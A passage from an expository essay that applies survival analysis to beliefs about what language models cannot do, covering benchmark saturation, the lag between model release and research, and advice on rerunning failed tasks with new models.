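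The last three beliefs still held when researchers most recently tested them. Statisticians call such observations *censored*, meaning that the lifetime is at least as long as the figure given but its full length is unknown. Each lifetime has to be measured to the most recent test and not to today's date, because the belief may have become false since then without anyone checking.

Leaving out the standing beliefs would make lifetimes look too short, and so would treating them as if they had fallen on the day of the last test. The *Kaplan–Meier method*, which medical researchers use to estimate how long patients survive, avoids both mistakes. It estimates the share of beliefs that last longer than t months as

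S(t) = ∏ (1 − dᵢ / nᵢ),

multiplying over every time tᵢ, up to t, at which a belief fell. Here dᵢ is the number of beliefs that fell at that age, and nᵢ is the number that had reached that age still standing and still under observation. A standing belief counts in n until its last test and then drops out.

| Age in months | Under observation (n) | Fell (d) | Share surviving, S(t) |
|---|---|---|---|
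| 2 | 10 | 1 | 90% |
| 5 | 9 | 1 | 80% |
| 16 | 6 | 1 | 67% |
| 18 | 5 | 1 | 53% |
| 20 | 4 | 1 | 40% |
| 26 | 3 | 1 | 27% |
| 27 | 2 | 1 | 13% |

Two beliefs that still stand drop out of the count at 8 and 13 months, which is why n falls from nine to six between the second row and the third. The median is 20 months, when the surviving share first drops below half. Among only the seven beliefs that have fallen, the median is 18 months.

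This number only illustrates the method. Ten hand-picked cases can't show how long beliefs about models usually last, and dating the planning belief from LeCun's lecture would by itself lower the median to 18 months. The method also assumes that people stop testing a belief for reasons unrelated to how soon it will be proved wrong. That is doubtful here, since researchers may lose interest in a limit once they expect the next model to pass it.

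### Why a half-life would mislead

It is tempting to turn the median into a half-life and say that half of all beliefs about models expire every 20 months. A half-life of h months means that

S(t) = 2^(−t/h),

and therefore that a belief is equally likely to fall in any month, however old it is and whatever the laboratories have just released. With a half-life of 20 months, the chance is about 3.4% a month.

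Three of the table's seven fallen beliefs were overturned in September 2024, all by the o1 models, because they had been trained in written reasoning. If each of the five beliefs still standing just before that release had an independent 3.4% chance of falling that month, the chance of losing at least three would have been about one in 2,700. The table exaggerates this cluster somewhat, since o1 is famous and people tested it on many things that earlier models had failed. Still, these three losses were closer to one event than to three, so the table contains less information than ten independent rows would. If OpenAI had released o1 six months later, the median would have been 26 months.

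Benchmark gains come in similar clusters. In *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, a podcast from Epoch AI, an institute that tracks AI progress, Greg Burnham counts roughly three waves in which models suddenly mastered tests that had been hard. The first was simple question answering, around the time of GPT-4. The second included some of the mathematics tests and came with the first reasoning models, and the third came when coding agents began to work.

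A belief's age is therefore a poor guide to how much longer it will last, and the cause of the failure it describes is a better one. If models fail because they answer without working through the problem, a single change in training could make every belief about those failures out of date, whether it is a month or four years old. A developer who relies on several such beliefs should expect them to go out of date together.

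### The beliefs that people remember

Overturned beliefs make good stories, so people repeat them. Few people write about a limit that was described correctly in 2023 and still exists.

The ten beliefs in the table are a small, non-random selection from the reported limitations of language models. *LLLMs* (2025), a survey of research on these limitations, found 14,648 relevant papers from 2022 to early 2025, with reasoning the most common topic.

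Suppose researchers state 100 beliefs, and 30 of them expire within two years. If a writer remembers half of the expired beliefs but only one in 20 of the others, the writer's list will have 15 expired beliefs and three or four that still stand. About 80% of the beliefs on the list will have expired, compared with 30% of all the beliefs stated. The Kaplan–Meier formula can't correct for this bias, because it only accounts for standing beliefs that are on the list.

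There is also some bias in the other direction, because many working beliefs last only a few weeks and nobody writes them down. The eight-week belief about context resets is on record only because Anthropic described its old harness. This bias probably matters less for published claims about what models can't do.

A fair study would choose the beliefs before anyone knew whether later models would overturn them. Researchers could take a random sample of papers from one quarter, set a pass mark for each limitation the papers claim, and rerun the tests on every major model released afterwards. *LLLMs* comes with a dataset of annotated abstracts that could supply the sample. Most of the work would be rebuilding the tests, many of which depend on unpublished software or settings.

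### How fast models improve

Without such a study, the speed of progress gives a rough idea of how soon beliefs might need revising. Single benchmarks measure that speed poorly. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* notes that a test can't separate two models that both score 0% or both score 100%, and that models don't stay between those extremes for long. Epoch AI therefore combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) reports that GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150 on this scale. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores 142.0.

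Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year for two years. Its newsletter of 11 November 2026 reported a record of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2. That is 24 points above GPT-5, which was released 15 months earlier, so the best score has recently risen faster, by about 19 points a year.

At 14 points a year, a task that needs a model 7 points better than today's best should become possible in about six months, and one that needs a model 28 points better should take two years. The lifespan of a belief that models can't do a task would then depend mostly on how far today's best model falls short. But nobody knows where most tasks lie on the scale, and some failures, such as context anxiety, have little to do with general ability.

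METR's measure is closer to everyday work. It defines a task's length as the time people take to complete it, then finds the length at which a model succeeds half the time. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR found that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that rate, the best models would succeed half the time on tasks eight times as long after three doublings, or about 21 months.

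It is now hard to tell whether that rate still holds, because many of the tasks are too easy for the leading models. According to *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 could reliably do all but perhaps a dozen of METR's tasks in early 2026. The remaining tasks are too few to measure a limit precisely, so a newer model's true limit could be much higher than its score suggests.

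Benchmarks also go out of date. Designers usually build them around what current models can't do, so each one tests a belief about models' limits at the time it was made. Anson, the host of Epoch AI's podcast, said that most benchmarks now last months and very good ones a year or two. Burnham's example of a durable benchmark is GPQA, a set of PhD-level science questions written in late 2023. He thinks models exhausted it only in the winter of 2025. Humanity's Last Exam, a harder set of questions, came out in early 2025. Understanding AI reports that the best model scored 13.4% on it at release and that Gemini 3.1 later reached 44.7%.

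*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) studied 60 benchmarks. It called a benchmark saturated when its top five models scored so closely that the differences could be noise, and 29 of the 60 met its threshold. Among benchmarks released in the previous two years, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old. The difference wasn't statistically significant, and it is much smaller than we would expect if benchmarks became saturated at a steady rate. But the sample consisted mostly of benchmarks that AI companies still reported or that other researchers often cited, so it may have left out many old ones that had become useless.

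Keeping the questions secret made no clear difference to how long a benchmark lasted, though only eight of the 60 had secret questions. Benchmarks written by experts tended to last longer than crowdsourced ones of similar age. This fits what Burnham says of GPQA, which paid specialists to check one another's questions.

The time a benchmark takes to saturate is only a rough guide to how long a belief about models holds. The measure Akhtar and colleagues used counts a benchmark as saturated even when five models are tied at a low score, so saturation doesn't always mean that models have mastered the test. Many beliefs are also disproved long before their benchmark is saturated. A score of 60%, for example, is enough to disprove the claim that models can't do such questions at all.

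### How old the evidence is when it appears

A belief can already be out of date when a reader first learns it. In Iacono's 40 studies, the newest model tested was typically 281 days old when the study appeared. The median was 395 days for journal articles and 56 for preprints. In 35 of the 40, at least one tested model already had a successor, and only three studies clearly included a rerun of their tests on a successor. Iacono chose the studies for variety, so these figures describe the sample and not research in general.

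*The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif, 2026) examined 11,628 publications, about half of which named a model that could be dated. The average age of the newest model named in each rose from about four months in early 2023 to about 18 months in the second quarter of 2026. The average would have reached almost 33 months if researchers had kept the same mix of model families as in 2023, so they were moving to newer models, but too slowly to stop the average age from rising.

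Randomised trials, the strongest kind of study, used the oldest models. The newest model in a trial was typically 21 months old, compared with three months in preprints. Bin Tareaf and colleagues attribute this to researchers' choice of models rather than the length of trials, because trials that named a model family still in development were no further behind than other studies. This argument isn't convincing, because a trial that began with the newest version of ChatGPT in 2023 and reported two years later would count as having chosen a discontinued model, even though the delay was the real problem. The comparison is also small, since only 22 trials named a family still in development.

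Careful researchers can have a good reason to use old models. Rudyk and colleagues published their comparison of prompting techniques in 2026, but chose only models whose training data ended before their programming tasks came out in February 2024, because a newer model might have seen the answers. This makes their results more trustworthy but less informative about the models people use now.

Gringras and Salahshoor measured the same lag in model ability rather than time. They found 18,574 papers that evaluated language models and, where they could, compared the tested models with the best one available at the time of testing. The median paper was 10.45 ECI points behind, and the gap grew by about 4 points a year. At the longer-term rate of progress of 14 points a year, 10.45 points is about nine months.

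Most papers don't give the date of their tests, so the researchers usually had to estimate it. Among the 746 papers that did give a date, the median gap was only 3.52 points, or about three months at the same rate. Authors who record the date may also be more careful to use recent models, so the true figure could lie anywhere between the two figures. More troubling, Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of the abstracts stated conclusions about "AI" in general instead of the models tested, so a reader can't tell from such an abstract that the finding might have expired.

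Scientists also use each new model for a shorter time. *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science* (Trišović, 2026) defines a model's lifespan as the time during which researchers adopt it at no less than half its peak rate. Among models released since 2019, lifespan fell by 23% with each later release year, so a model released three years after another lasted less than half as long. Trišović had to leave out models whose use was still rising, an error the Kaplan–Meier method avoids. This may exaggerate the trend, because the data include a recent model only if its use peaked early. Still, the trend remained when the analysis covered only models above a minimum age. Once researchers abandon a model, the rules of thumb they formed on it lose most of their practical value, whether or not they fail on a later model.

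### Keeping failed tasks and rerunning them

Nobody can say in advance when a belief will expire, so it is practical to keep checking. Ethan Mollick, quoted in Willison (2024), recommends that organisations keep an "impossibility list" of things that AI definitely can't do in their own experiments but can almost do, and try them again when a new model comes out. His example from July 2024 was that no AI could create a satisfying puzzle or mystery for a person to solve. There is no set standard for "satisfying" in this example, so two people could easily disagree about whether the belief is still true.

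An entry on the list is more useful if it records the exact prompt, the model's full name, the settings, the tools, the date and what would count as success. It should also reflect a serious attempt, since a bad prompt can make a model fail at a task it can do. Burnham suggests spending about half a day trying to get a model to do the task before concluding that it can't.

One success is not enough to remove an entry if the task has to work every time. Suppose models succeed at a task 10% of the time and never improve. A developer who tries it once on each of ten releases has a 65% chance of seeing at least one success (1 − 0.9¹⁰). If the developer instead required nine successes in ten attempts on the same model, the task would almost never pass.

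Rerunning the old model alongside the new one also helps, because the test may have changed instead of the model. This is often impossible because companies withdraw their older models. *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (2026) counts the days between a paper's publication and the retirement of the model it used, and assigns no retirement date to models with downloadable weights. A developer who expects to compare results over several years therefore has a reason to include at least one model with downloadable weights.

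Prompts need the same treatment as tasks. *小実験で試す、1〜2年前に作りこんだプロンプト最適化* (Maruoka, 2026) describes a routine for prompts that a company wrote one or two years ago. To imitate such a prompt, Maruoka asked a small model with reasoning switched off to draw a park with a swing and a bench, and added an instruction whenever something came out wrong. The prompt grew from 244 characters to 3,665. The next step is to give the long prompt to GPT-6.2 Sol, delete some of the instructions, and check whether the drawings still pass on five criteria, such as whether the ropes hold up the swing's seat. The shortest version that passes is then used to make three new drawings, which must all pass and score at least as high on average as three new drawings made with the long prompt.

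The final check is meant to catch a lucky result, but three drawings are too few. If the shorter prompt spoils one drawing in five, all three will still pass about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 51%). Maruoka also separates instructions that make up for a model's weakness from those that describe what the company wants. Only the first group should become unnecessary as models improve, since no model can apply a company's standards without being given them.

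Rerunning everything at every release would be too expensive for most teams. Anthropic recommends retesting assumptions about Claude at each "step change" in its ability, but a developer may recognise such a step only after running some tests. Iacono suggests choosing in advance a small set of cases most likely to change the conclusion, such as difficult or borderline ones. Authors would then run only those cases on the new model and publish the results in a dated supplement. It is not yet known whether such a small set predicts the result of a full rerun. Iacono also asks authors to date their sentences, for example by writing "GPT-4o, queried in September 2024, achieved 68%" instead of "Large language models achieve 68%", which may be false by the time the paper is in print.

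Hyung Won Chung, then a researcher at OpenAI, gave similar advice in a 2023 talk, *Large Language Models (in 2023)*. He suggested that when an idea fails, people should say that it does not work yet. He told researchers to document experiments that failed because the model wasn't capable enough, make them easy to rerun, and try them again as soon as a better model came out.

This is good advice about what to do with a failed experiment, but it can turn into the assumption that every limit will fall. No new release will enable a model to supply the password to a stranger's email account. Retesting also can't settle some of the broadest claims about current models, because nobody has agreed on a test. The Decoder's *Former OpenAI researcher says current AI models can't learn from mistakes* reports that Jerry Tworek, who worked on OpenAI's reasoning models, said on a podcast that models have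 no good way to update their knowledge after a failure. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* quotes an interview in which Ilya Sutskever, one of OpenAI's founders, said that if language models turned out to be worth less than people hoped, the most likely reason would be reliability. Either claim could remain true for many years or already be partly wrong.

A team that builds a product around an ability models don't have yet is betting on when the ability will arrive, as well as whether it will. Scores from the last few releases can help the team decide whether to wait. Waiting is probably worthwhile if scores on the task have gone from 5% to 20% to 40%, and much riskier if they have stayed near zero. But scores on the disguised Blocksworld problems had never reached 5% before o1-preview solved more than half of them, so a flat record doesn't prove that a limit will last.
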